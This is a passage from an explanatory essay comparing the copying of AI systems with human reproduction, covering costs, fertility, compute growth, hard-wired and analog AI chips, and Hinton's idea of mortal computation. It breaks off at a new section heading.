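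Robots are also a long way from building themselves. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), a mathematical study of robot populations, distinguishes populations that exist only because human industry keeps producing them from populations that replace their own losses. Roughly, robots sustain themselves once they make at least one replacement for each robot that breaks down. Even then, shortages could cap their number. Today people and conventional factories make almost all robots, so the current population belongs to the first group.

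Automation would probably not speed up copying at first, because the capacity added already doubles every nine months, faster than Binder's automated economy could. The chip industry can grow this fast because it is small. AI infrastructure took about 0.3% of the world's economic output in 2025, so its builders can still draw engineers, turbines and wafers from other industries. If spending nearly doubled each year, it would approach a tenth of world output in the early 2030s, leaving much less to draw from. How fast the number of copies could grow would then depend largely on whether robots could build fabs and power stations.

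## How does copying AI compare with human reproduction?

A new chip factory takes three to five years to reach full output, which is slower than copying a file but faster than producing a skilled person. One could object that AI might multiply much as humans do, since every human worker also needs scarce hardware, a body and a brain. Judging this objection is easier if we separate making the body and brain from teaching the brain skills.

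### Nine months for the brain, two decades for the skills

Making a human body and brain takes nine months and few materials. A pregnancy requires about 80,000 extra kilocalories, roughly what an adult eats in five weeks. KFF, a health-policy organisation, put the average cost of pregnancy and birth in the United States, where medical care is expensive, at about $19,000 in 2022 for women with employer insurance. A newborn's brain weighs a little over a quarter as much as an adult's, and most of the remaining growth happens by the age of six, supplied by ordinary food. Human reproduction needs no rare equipment, and no company controls it.

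About 132.5 million babies are born each year, according to a UN figure in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. INED's *All countries*, a table from France's population research institute, gives UN projections for 2026 of a world population of 8.3 billion, with 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people. At the resulting growth rate of 0.83% a year, the population would take more than 80 years to double. Growth peaked at over 2% a year in 1963, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. Africa's population still grows by 2.2% a year, while Europe's is shrinking.

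Raising and educating a child costs much more than the birth. The finance company LendingTree estimates that an American couple on a median income will spend $303,418 to raise a child to 18 at 2026 prices, according to CBS News' *Raising a child now costs over $300,000*. Four years of college would add about $152,000. Taxpayers fund most schooling separately, and public schools spent $17,619 per pupil in fiscal 2024, or about $229,000 over 13 years, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Public School Spending Per Pupil Reaches Historic High in 2024* (2026). An American college graduate therefore costs about $685,000 to raise and educate, about 36 times the cost of the birth.

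Much of that money pays for food, housing and child care, which a child would need even without schooling. But the total leaves out the parents' unpaid time and the wages that students give up while they study. In rich countries, education alone costs about $233,000 per student for six years of primary school, six of secondary school and four of university, based on the averages in the OECD's *Education financing*.

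### Why a clone would have to go to school

Children do not inherit what their parents have learned, because eggs and sperm carry no record of it. The human genome is also too small to list a brain's connections. It has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it holds about 750 MB of information. A brain has at least 10^14 synapses, and recording a single bit about each would take 12.5 TB, some 17,000 times as much. Genes can still guide how a brain grows and learns.

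Identical twins are natural clones, as the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Cloning Fact Sheet* explains, and each twin has to learn to read separately. A person cloned in a laboratory would be in the same position. The University of Utah's teaching site on genetics takes the example of a student who wants a clone to do the homework. The clone would begin as an embryo, and it would need a surrogate mother and years of growth before it could hold a pencil. It would also become a very different person because its experiences would differ, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Should Humans Be Cloned?*

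People with the same genes can score differently on general ability tests because of their schooling. Horvath and Fabricant (2025), as reported by ScienceAlert, sorted 87 pairs of identical twins by how similar their schooling had been. Twins who grew up apart and went to very different schools differed by about 15 IQ points, roughly as much as two strangers do. Only ten pairs were in that group, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

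*Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment*, which pooled twin studies from 16 countries, attributed 43% of the differences in how far people go in education to genes and 31% to the environment that twins share, such as their family. These percentages describe differences between people, not how much of an education a child is born with.

Cloning a person is like copying an AI model's design and learning procedure without its trained weights. A developer could do the same with an AI system by taking the code and starting from random weights, but this would be expensive because the developer would have to pay for all of the training again.

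### Training once and training every time

At a summit in India in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared training an AI with training a person. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He was answering a question about the energy used for each ChatGPT reply. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient* reports his argument that a person needs about 20 years of food before giving a smart answer.

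A human body uses about 100 watts, or roughly 17,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. A training run that drew 100 megawatts for 100 days would use 240 million kilowatt-hours, as much as the food energy needed to raise nearly 14,000 people to age 20. Each additional person needs another 17,500 kilowatt-hours, but additional instances of the AI need no further training, so if a million instances ran, the training energy would come to 240 kilowatt-hours each. This calculation leaves out the advantage the AI gets from learning largely from text that educated people had already written.

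Counting computation instead of energy gives a similar result. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use an estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP. If a model trained with 10^29 FLOP were as capable as a person, its training would have used 100,000 times as much computation as the person's learning. But a company running more than 100,000 instances of the model would have used less training computation per worker than a person's learning takes.

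The expensive step therefore differs between the two. Human reproduction can produce new brains almost anywhere, but families and schools then have to train each person. An AI developer trains a model once but has to keep buying scarce machines to run more copies.

| | One more human worker | One more AI instance |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Nine months, then 18 to 22 years | Minutes if chips are free, otherwise months or years |
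| Money | About $685,000 for an American graduate | About $550 for a new stored copy, then a few cents to about $50 an hour to run |
| What must be repeated | Pregnancy, care and the entire education | Chips and electricity, but no training |
| Who decides | The parents | Whoever controls the weights and the chips |
| Who owns the result | Nobody, and workers keep their own wages | The system's owner, who keeps what it earns |
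| Response to higher pay | Few extra births, which add workers two decades later | Idle chips fill within minutes, and orders for new ones follow |

### What happens when pay rises

Parents pay much of the cost of raising a worker but have no claim on the worker's wages. An employer who expects to need more engineers in 2046 cannot pay for extra births now and own the resulting engineers. High wages therefore give nobody a strong financial reason to produce more people.

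In the past, greater wealth led to more people. Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* describes a loop that may have driven the world economy for thousands of years. People had ideas, the ideas raised output, families with more food had more surviving children, and the larger population had more ideas. The loop ended during the demographic transition, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

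Karnofsky then imagines a machine that makes instant copies of adults. In his example, 100 people each produce one unit of goods a year, and making a copy takes ten units. If they use all their output to make copies, the population grows by 10% in the first year. Their ideas also raise output per person by 5%, so the population grows by 10.5% in the second year, and the rate keeps rising. The machine restores the loop because it turns output directly into more adults, without the wait for children to grow up.

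Governments have tried to raise births with money, without much success. Norway greatly expanded paid maternity leave in the late 1980s and early 1990s with no visible effect on fertility, according to the magazine Reason. Longer leave in Sweden produced a baby boom and then a baby bust, because women had their next child sooner instead of having more children. Cash payments in Spain and Alaska also changed when people had children but not how many. Some other studies have found small increases in births.

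The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick (2026) think humanity has probably fallen below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps a population stable. They studied 236 countries and territories and found fertility trending downward in 219, with no sign of levelling off. They add in their abstract, reprinted in *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, that no economic force pushes fertility back up to 2.1 children. They conjecture that modern life makes it expensive to have a third child and cheap to have none.

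Their estimate of 2.19 children per woman is just below the replacement rate they calculate, 2.20, and the UN's estimate is 2.23, so measurement error could reverse the result. Whichever number is right, births respond only weakly to money. Higher pay does bring more workers to particular places and jobs. If hospitals raise nurses' wages, they can attract nurses from abroad within months and new trainees within a few years. But those people leave other jobs or countries, so the world has no more workers than before.

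The owner of an AI system collects what each instance earns, so higher pay is a direct reason to add more. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that companies can build hardware rapidly as long as the hardware's output covers the cost of making it. Suppose one H100-equivalent runs an AI worker whose output is worth $10 an hour. If the hardware cost $50,000 to build and about 13 cents an hour to power, it would pay for itself in seven months of continuous work. The owner could then buy a second machine if the work still sold for $10 an hour and a chipmaker had one to sell.

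### Growth of 4% and growth of 150%

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's supply of effective human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. It grows faster than the population because a growing share of people work in research, but this cannot go on forever. For 4% growth to continue, that share would have to double about every 22 years.

One estimate is that compute for running AI models grows roughly 2.5-fold a year, or 150%. A workforce growing 4% a year takes about 18 years to double, while one growing 2.5-fold a year takes about nine months.

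MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. Multiplied together, the two estimates allow for 25 times as many instances each year, a growth rate 600 times that of human research effort. Humans have no equivalent to this gain in efficiency, since nobody can redesign a brain to run on two watts instead of 20. The efficiency part of the calculation is also less certain, because it assumes that developers use every gain to run more instances instead of more capable ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a lower average, about 12-fold a year over the next decade, if AI does not speed up its own development.

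Even counting only hardware, AI can expand far faster than the human population, because the number of AI chips can double in a year. The growth of chip supply will probably slow within a few years, but at only 30% a year it would still be about 36 times as fast as population growth. Epoch AI bases the case for explosive economic growth on this difference.

AI's high growth rate matters because the starting number is no longer tiny. If all the AI chips in service ran AI workers, they could do the work of about 40 million to 600 million people on tasks the models can do. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that would pass the world's 3.5 billion workers in two to five years. The human workforce cannot respond that quickly. However much wages rise, the world cannot have more than about 132 million 20-year-olds in 2046, because those people are being born this year.

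### Does hardware limit people in the same way?

Hardware limits the human population too, in the sense that every person needs their own brain. But the analogy with AI works differently for each of the possible limits on copying, which are price, speed and the maximum number of copies.

The comparison with human reproduction fails for price. A human body needs a few dollars' worth of food a day, yet a software engineer costs an employer $50 to $100 an hour. The difference exists because people with the right skills are scarce and took years to acquire them. An AI's skills cost almost nothing to duplicate, so hardware and electricity account for nearly all the cost of another hour of its work.

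The analogy with human reproduction works better for speed, but only once every suitable chip is busy. Then another instance needs a new machine, just as another worker needs a new body. Adding human workers would still be slower, mostly because they need 18 to 22 years of upbringing and education after birth, whereas a new chip can start work as soon as the model has loaded.

Chips, unlike brains, can also be reassigned by their owners. In about ten minutes, an operator can replace a model that translates documents with one that writes software. A human translator needs years of study to become a software engineer, and an experienced engineer's skills are lost when the engineer dies. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners would often delete older digital minds and run the newest version on the same machines. An improved model could therefore replace an entire AI workforce without new hardware,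 whereas better schools affect the human workforce one generation at a time.

The strongest similarity is that energy limits the size of both populations. Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle draws about 1,600 watts per H100-equivalent. If each H100-equivalent does the work of 15 people, that is about 107 watts per worker, nearly the same as a human body uses. If it does the work of one person, matching the world's workforce would take 5.6 terawatts, more than one and a half times the average output of all the world's power stations. Newer chips need about half as much power, but with one worker per H100-equivalent, an AI workforce would still reach the limits of today's electricity supply before it was much larger than the human one.

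Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the human population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056, while the UN's medium projection is a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084. In both forecasts, the population then shrinks because people choose to have few children, not because the world cannot feed more. The owner of an AI system has reason to keep adding instances as long as each new one earns more than it costs to run, so energy and materials are much more likely to determine the final number of AI workers than of people.

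## Would chips built for a single model make copying slower?

An owner can usually load any model onto any suitable chip, so copies can fill existing hardware within minutes. Chip designers can trade that flexibility for speed and lower power use. At the extreme, they build a chip that runs only one model, so an owner who wants more copies has to order more chips from a factory.

Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021), in *Poll*, asked readers of an online forum which variables would matter most for how AI turns out. Steven Byrnes suggested the degree to which human-level AI would depend on unusual hardware. At one end of his range, the AI runs well on common chips and a custom chip makes it perhaps 10% faster. At the other, it runs a trillion times faster on a room-sized quantum computer that only one company knows how to make. If the AI needed a strange new processor, Byrnes wrote, governments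 might be able to control who ran it for a couple of years, until someone reinvented or stole the technology, but he thought even this was fairly far-fetched.

Another reader replied that custom hardware was unlikely to run more than 100 times faster than the chips that major AI companies use, and that they would have bet on less than 10 times. Byrnes answered that he didn't really know. He guessed that exotic hardware might cut energy use by many orders of magnitude but would probably help less in other ways. He put the chance of an overwhelming quantum speed-up below 5%.

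Several newer chips are near the easy end of this range. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, does more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell in almost every test. Jalapeño also runs other companies' models, including DeepSeek's R1, and has run the video game Doom. Such chips load a model's weights from a file, so making a new copy takes minutes.

### Weights in the wiring

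Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, makes chips that cannot load a new model. Its HC1 chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The chip stores the weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are set during manufacturing. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. Both are metal layers, so the wiring pattern determines the weights. Taalas keeps the details secret, but its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told The Next Platform in *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and multiply by it.

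Ordinary chips fetch the weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for every token. Taalas's HC1 chip does the arithmetic where the weights are stored, and keeps each conversation's working memory in SRAM, a fast memory on the same chip. It therefore needs no HBM, advanced packaging or liquid cooling, as Bajic explained in *The path to ubiquitous AI* when the chip launched in February 2026.

Taalas measured HC1 at about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, nearly ten times as fast as the best competing system and 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. Bajic said HC1 also costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. If a far more capable model ran at this speed, it could write the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 uses for a day of human software work in 47 seconds to eight minutes. An owner might then need fewer copies, because each would finish much sooner.

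Llama 3.1 8B is much too weak for such work, and Taalas weakened it further by storing its weights in a mix of three and six bits. The next generation, HC2, will use four-bit weights in a standard format. HC1 supports LoRA adapters, so a firm can add some of what a system has learned on the job without ordering new chips.

Taalas says it can turn a new model into working hardware in two months. An advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab, but a factory could print the layers that are the same for every model in advance, then add the two model-specific metal layers when the weights arrive. Taalas's first chip appeared 19 months after the model it runs, Llama 3.1 8B, but the company spent much of that time designing the chip. The gap is therefore weak evidence for the longer delay that Willison (2026) suspected in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*.

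### How many chips a large model would fill

Taalas's HC1 chip holds 8 billion parameters, and the company expects HC2 to hold 20 billion. A trillion-parameter model would need 125 HC1s or 50 HC2s, whereas its weights would fit on 13 H100s at one byte per parameter. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, would need 200 HC1s or 80 HC2s, and Kimi K3 would need 350 or 140.

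Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports a more favourable figure of 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek's R1 on 30 chips. R1 has 671 billion parameters, or about 22 billion per chip, so the figure cannot be for HC1 and is probably a projection for the next generation of chips.

Each of the 125 chips holds a different part of the model and needs its own wiring pattern. Factories print these patterns through photomasks, plates that each carry the design of one layer, and a full set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the most direct design for GPT-oss 120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, would need over 200 sets of masks, costing at least $6 billion.

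Their own design, which they have simulated but not built, is far cheaper because four-bit weights can take only 16 values. Suppose an artificial neuron has 2,880 inputs. Instead of multiplying each input by its weight separately, the chip sends all the inputs that share a weight value *a* to the same region, adds them and multiplies once:

*ax*₁ + *ax*₂ + … + *ax*ₙ = *a*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ)

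This replaces 2,880 multiplications with 16. The weights are stored in the routes of the wires in the upper metal layers. The model fits on 16 chips, which share 60 of their 70 mask layers, including all that need EUV light. Liu and colleagues estimate that the first version would cost $184 million to develop and that each later change of weights would cost $44.3 million.

If *F* is this one-time cost, *N* the number of sets of chips that the owner orders, and *m* the cost of manufacturing one set, then

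cost per set = *F*/*N* + *m*

With *F* at $44.3 million, the cost per set is the full $44.3 million if only one set is made, $44,300 if a thousand are made, and $443 if 100,000 are made. Hard-wiring therefore suits an owner who wants a huge number of copies of one model, but it is a poor choice for a firm that wants a few private ones.

The one-time cost also grows with the model, because a larger model needs more chips, each wired differently. About $37 million of the $44.3 million is for masks, or $2.3 million per chip design. At the same density, a trillion-parameter model would fill 133 chips, and the masks for each new version would cost about $310 million, roughly a fifth of what a leading model of autumn 2026 probably cost to train. Taalas changes only two layers for each model and uses an older manufacturing process, so its masks should be much cheaper. Its vice president of products,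 Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as customising a chip for it in reasonable volumes.

Liu and colleagues also estimate that their 16 chips would generate about 250,000 tokens a second, 5,555 times as many as one H100. This implies that an H100 generates only 45 tokens a second, which is far too low for a chip that serves many users at once. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, a larger model, suggest about 2,200 tokens a second per H100. On that basis, the 16 chips would match at most about 110 H100s, or about seven per chip. That would still be a large gain, but much smaller than the estimated 5,555-fold one.

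### Conversations still need memory

While HBM remains scarce, chips that work without it, such as HC1, could allow more copies than the usual supply chain can support. HC1 also uses TSMC's 6-nanometre process, so it doesn't compete with Nvidia's Rubin for 3-nanometre production lines. About 56 chips of HC1's size fit on a wafer, so a million would take about 18,000 wafers, compared with the roughly 13 million wafers of all kinds that TSMC shipped in 2024. A million chips could hold 8,000 loaded copies of a trillion-parameter model, each serving many instances.

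But hard-wiring removes only the memory that holds the weights. Each conversation's working memory changes constantly, so it cannot be wired in. Liu and colleagues kept HBM in their design to store it, and their 16 chips also have about 5 GB of SRAM for it. GPT-oss 120B produces about 37,000 numbers of working memory per token. At one byte each, the SRAM would hold the working memory for about 139,000 tokens, enough for one agent with a long prompt or 216 users with about 640 tokens each.

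Hard-wiring the weights would free a smaller share of HBM in larger systems. When AMD ran Kimi K3 on eight chips, the weights took up about two thirds of the HBM. On 64 chips, which is closer to what Moonshot recommends for regular service, they would take up less than a tenth, and conversations could fill most of the rest. Hard-wired chips would still save the time that ordinary chips spend rereading the weights. They would help most with short requests and least with agents that read very long documents, and those agents are the copies most like human workers.

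### Chips that go out of date with the model

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it would buy Taalas and combine its technology with AMD's Instinct GPUs. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion, including up to $1.4 billion that AMD will pay only if certain conditions are met. That is a large bet on a company that had spent only $30 million to develop its first product. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* notes that AMD hasn't said which products will use the technology or when they will go on sale.

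The greatest weakness of a hard-wired chip is probably that it cannot switch to a better model. When one appears, owners of HC1 chips have to throw them away or keep using the old model.

Taalas says a hard-wired chip costs a twentieth as much to build as a GPU that does the same work. If the GPU lasts five years, the hard-wired chip breaks even after three months of use, leaving aside masks and electricity. GPT-6 Astra had a successor after about two and a half months, so a chip for it that took two months to make would have been in service for about two weeks before its model was out of date. DeepSeek also replaced the weights of V4-Pro in August, when the model left its preview stage.

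With a new model every year, the chip would work for ten months, and the twentyfold saving would shrink to about threefold. The Next Platform argued that major releases were becoming less frequent and that users grow attached to particular models. The 2026 release dates suggest otherwise for the leading models, but plenty of routine work doesn't need the newest one. A company that translates millions of product descriptions might run the same model for years. AMD's plan to use the chips alongside GPUs suits this split, since the GPUs can run new models.

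### When the material does the calculation

HC1 still computes with ordinary digital circuits. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the network into a material whose physics carries out the calculation. The main example is a thin rod of glass. Each parameter is a tiny change in how strongly the glass bends light in a region about a thousandth of a millimetre across. A device encodes the input in laser pulses, which scatter and interfere as they cross the rod, and detectors at the far end read the output. The pulses must be intense enough for the glass to respond nonlinearly, because a network needs nonlinear steps to do more than a single multiplication by a table of weights.

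A rod with 10^12 parameters would be a millimetre wide and a metre long. Wright and colleagues estimate that one pass through it would use about 100 microjoules. Digital chips that spend a trillionth of a joule on each parameter would use 1 joule, 10,000 times as much. The rod's advantage grows with size because most of its energy goes into sending light in and reading it out. At 10^18 parameters, the advantage would be 100-million-fold.

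Wright and colleagues stress that these are rough physics estimates, and the costs of the surrounding equipment may be off by more than a factor of ten. The comparison assumes that digital chips use every parameter for every token. K3 uses about one in 27, and for such a model the 10,000-fold advantage would shrink to under 400-fold.

Nobody has built anything like this, and the obstacles are serious:

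- No factory can reliably make three-dimensional structures with a trillion designed features, and a single defect could ruin a device.
- To train the network, developers would have to simulate the physics of the glass, which costs far more than ordinary training and would never match the real device exactly.
- Nobody knows how to convert the weights of an existing model such as GPT-5 into a design for the material.
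- Two devices from the same factory might behave differently, so each might need its own correction after manufacture.

The last problem matters most for copying, because if the devices differ, each new copy needs some training of its own, though much less than the original network did. If all the devices behave alike, engineers can work out one correction and use it for every copy.

### What the factory cannot take away

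For hard-wired digital chips, copying would be as slow as making the chips. Each additional loaded copy would need a new set of chips, and putting each new version of the model on chips would take at least two months. But the developer would still have the weights as a file on disk. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, for example, and run it on an ordinary computer without Taalas's hard-wired chips.

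A company that suddenly needed more copies could therefore rent GPUs and have the copies running within minutes. It would pay more for each hour of work, perhaps 20 times as much by Taalas's figures, until the factory delivered the cheaper chips. Hard-wiring gives owners a slower, cheaper way to add copies, and they can still rent GPUs, so it would increase the total number of copies unless it took factory capacity away from ordinary chips.

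This fallback would disappear if the specialised hardware were so much better that ordinary chips could not run the model. A model with 10^18 parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 12.5 million H100s, equivalent to nearly a third of the computing capacity of all AI chips in service. If human-level AI needed a model that large and only glass rods could run it, a factory would have to make every copy.

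That outcome is unlikely, because developers have to train a model before they can hard-wire it, and ordinary chips that can train a model can also run it. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their devices would make only inference cheaper, and that training a model beyond some size would be too expensive even with efficient simulations on digital computers. They suggest combining thousands of smaller devices under a digital "manager" model, or using existing devices to help design larger ones. Either method could produce a system too large for any GPU cluster to run, but a factory could still reuse the digital plans for the devices.

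## Could human-level AI need hardware whose learning cannot be copied?

A hard-wired chip or a glass rod is made from a digital file, so a factory can always make another. If a machine did its learning inside the material itself, there would be no such file, and the factory could make only blank devices that had to learn everything again.

### Hinton's mortal computer

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a 2023 talk at MIT, Hinton describes a tradeoff between hardware whose learning cannot be copied and digital computers. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need very precise manufacturing, but every chip does the same thing with the same numbers. A model can therefore outlast any machine it runs on, which is why Hinton calls it immortal.

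People needed this reliability because they wanted to tell computers exactly what to do. A computer that learns from examples may not need it. Engineers could build one from low-power analog parts, which represent numbers as continuous physical quantities such as voltages, and accept that each part behaves a little differently. Training would fit the weights to the particular parts of that machine, so its knowledge would be lost when the machine broke.

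Suppose a network needs a weight of 0.5, and the part that holds it passes 10% more current than it should. Training on that machine will set the part to about 0.45, which compensates for the extra current. If someone copies the 0.45 to a second machine, where the same part passes 10% less current than it should, the weight acts as 0.405, nearly a fifth too small. The other weights would be wrong by different amounts.

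The quirks also make such a machine hard to train. Developers train today's models by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's calculations to find how much each weight contributed to the error. This requires an exact description of every calculation, and nobody has one for a machine full of irregular parts. The crudest alternative is to nudge one weight, run the machine again and see whether the error falls. With a trillion weights, that takes a trillion runs to adjust each weight once, while backpropagation finds all the adjustments with one forward and one backward pass.

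Hinton proposed a better method in 2022, in the paper that introduced the term "mortal computation". In his "forward-forward" method, each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data, with no backward pass. On handwritten digits, its error rate was roughly 1.4%, about the same as backpropagation's, but it needed about three times as many passes through the data. It did somewhat worse than backpropagation on small colour photographs. In his MIT abstract, Hinton acknowledges that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

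### Exchanging weights and teaching by example

Digital copies can learn as a group. Suppose *N* copies start with the same weights *w* and each reads different data. Copy *i* works out a gradient *g*ᵢ, a list of how the error would change with each weight, and every copy then makes the same update:

*w* ← *w* − *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)/*N*

where *η* sets the size of the step. All the copies still match afterwards, and each has learned from everything the others read. The method works only if a given weight does the same job in every copy, and on analog machines with different quirks it doesn't.

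Analog machines would have to share knowledge by distillation, in which a younger machine learns to imitate an older one's outputs. Hinton compares this to education, which he calls "a slow and painful process". In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said that a sentence carries about 100 bits, even if the listener understands it perfectly, while copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange trillions of bits each time they average their gradients. A person speaking one sentence every four seconds, nonstop, would need almost 1,300 years to convey a trillion bits, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link carries in 100 seconds.

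Comparing a trillion-bit gradient exchange with a 100-bit sentence exaggerates the advantage of digital copies, because most of the bits in a gradient carry little information. Yujun Lin and colleagues found in 2017 that 99.9% of the gradient traffic in training across many machines was redundant. If a trillion bits shrink to a billion, one exchange still carries as many bits as ten million sentences. The abstract of Hinton's June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, similarly describes digital copies as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

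### The case for building mortal machines

In *Mortal Computation* (2023), computer scientist Alexander Ororbia and neuroscientist Karl Friston argue that a crucial route to artificial general intelligence is to build machines whose software cannot be separated from their hardware.

Their first reason is energy. Moving data between a processor and a separate memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic on those data. A brain avoids this movement because its connections both store what it knows and do the processing. Ororbia and Friston also expect such hardware to be cheaper to make.

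The second reason is that a living thing uses its intelligence to stay alive in a changing environment, and its body shapes how it thinks. Ororbia and Friston believe that machine intelligence may also need a physical self that it maintains and could lose. They admit that engineers would give up the ability to copy programs between machines, and that the programs could be brittle.

Neither reason requires hardware whose learning cannot be copied. The energy argument supports putting memory and arithmetic in the same place, which Taalas already does in a digital chip whose weights anyone can download. The survival argument supports giving AI a body, but a robot that can run out of power can still have a digital controller, and its owner can keep a copy of the weights. The suggestion that general intelligence may need mortal hardware was also more plausible in 2023, before ordinary digital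 models could do much professional work.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that analog hardware could ever be indispensable. Olivier Bournez's chapter in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) reviews what a standard mathematical model of analog computers can do. In this model, a machine that has to tolerate even tiny disturbances, as every physical device must, can compute exactly the same things as a digital computer. An imaginary machine that handled infinitely precise numbers, with no such disturbances, could solve problems that no digital computer can.

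The equivalence also loosely covers efficiency. Analog and digital hardware can each imitate the other with at most a polynomial increase in effort, though that increase can still be enormous in practice. An analog mind might be a million times cheaper to run than its digital imitation. Under this theory, human-level AI could "need" uncopyable hardware only because the digital alternative would cost too much.

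### Multiplying with resistors

The hardware closest to Hinton's idea is the analog in-memory chip. Its core is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a programmable resistor at each crossing. Each resistor stores one weight as its conductance, *G*, which measures how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the input numbers as voltages, *V*, to the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each resistor is *G* × *V*, and the currents that flow into the same column add up:

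*I*ⱼ = *G*₁ⱼ*V*₁ + *G*₂ⱼ*V*₂ + … + *G*ₙⱼ*V*ₙ

If a column has resistors with conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens and the rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the current is 1 + 4 = 5 microamps. A neural network spends most of its computing time on sums like this. A grid of a thousand rows and a thousand columns does a million multiplications in one step without moving any weights. Many designs use a pair of resistors for each weight and subtract one current from the other, so that a weight can be negative. Converters at the edges of the grid turn digital inputs into voltages and the currents back into digital numbers.

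*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites studies that project analog compute-in-memory chips to be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, for models that fit on the analog chips. Few models are small enough to fit. According to Wright and colleagues, the largest programmable arrays hold about 10^6 parameters, and chips that combine many arrays hold fewer than 10^8. A trillion-parameter model would need more than 10,000 such chips, compared with 125 of Taalas's hard-wired HC1 chips.

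No two resistors hold quite the same value, because each one stores its value in the arrangement of its atoms. In phase-change memory, for example, the conductance depends on how much of a tiny dot of material is crystalline and how much is glassy. The same electrical pulse never leaves two dots in exactly the same state. Reading a value adds noise, and the value then drifts, roughly according to

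*G*(*t*) = *G*₀ × (*t*/*t*₀)^(−*ν*)

where *G*₀ is the conductance at an early time *t*₀. With a typical *ν* of 0.05, a device loses about 36% of its conductance between the end of its first hour and the end of its first year. A neighbour with a *ν* of 0.06 loses 42%. The chip can correct for the average loss by multiplying all its outputs by one number, but that number is slightly wrong for every individual device.

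Measurements on real devices show the same pattern. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) tested memory cells that store a weight as trapped electric charge. The experimenters set the cells to currents between 0.4 and 80 billionths of an amp, left them at room temperature and measured them again after 10, 30 and 60 days. Changing the voltage used to read the cells corrected most of the average drift but not the differences between devices, which were largest where the average drift was largest.

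### Writing trained weights into an analog chip

Together, these errors seriously reduce a model's accuracy when someone trains it on ordinary chips and then writes its weights into an analog one. Karfakis and Gupta simulated this for arrays of one kind of programmable resistor. One day after programming, the accuracy of the image-recognition model ViT-B/16 had fallen from 84.5% to 37.4%, and that of Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter language model Phi-4 from 74.4% to 27.0%.

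They then recovered most of the loss without retraining either model. Their method relies on the fact that one large weight makes all the others less accurate. The array has a fixed range of conductances, so the largest weight determines the scale *s*, the amount of weight each unit of conductance must represent. A disturbance Δ*G* in a resistor changes its weight by *s*Δ*G*.

Karfakis and Gupta therefore mixed the weights together before writing them to spread out the large ones. A group of weights such as 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes four weights of size 4, some of them negative. The largest weight is now half as big, so *s* can be half as big, and each disturbance does half the damage. Digital circuits reverse the mixing afterwards, so an ideal array would give exactly the same answer. They also subtracted the average input from what the array receives and added its effect back digitally, since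 that effect never changes. ViT-B/16 recovered to 82.9% and Phi-4 to 72.2%, within 2.2 points of normal accuracy.

This is a simulation, and physical chips may have faults it leaves out. Long tasks could also be harder than test questions. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) points out that a language model that writes one token at a time builds on its own early mistakes, so small hardware errors can grow into large ones. It suggests using models that keep uncertain words open to revision.

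Earlier methods trained the model to tolerate simulated analog errors. This can take billions of tokens of extra training, which is expensive, but a developer doesn't have to repeat it for every chip. With either approach, the weights stay in an ordinary file and each chip receives its own slightly inaccurate copy. The researchers closest to making analog AI practical are therefore trying to make the quirks of individual devices harmless, while Hinton's mortal computer would use them.

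### Computers made of living cells

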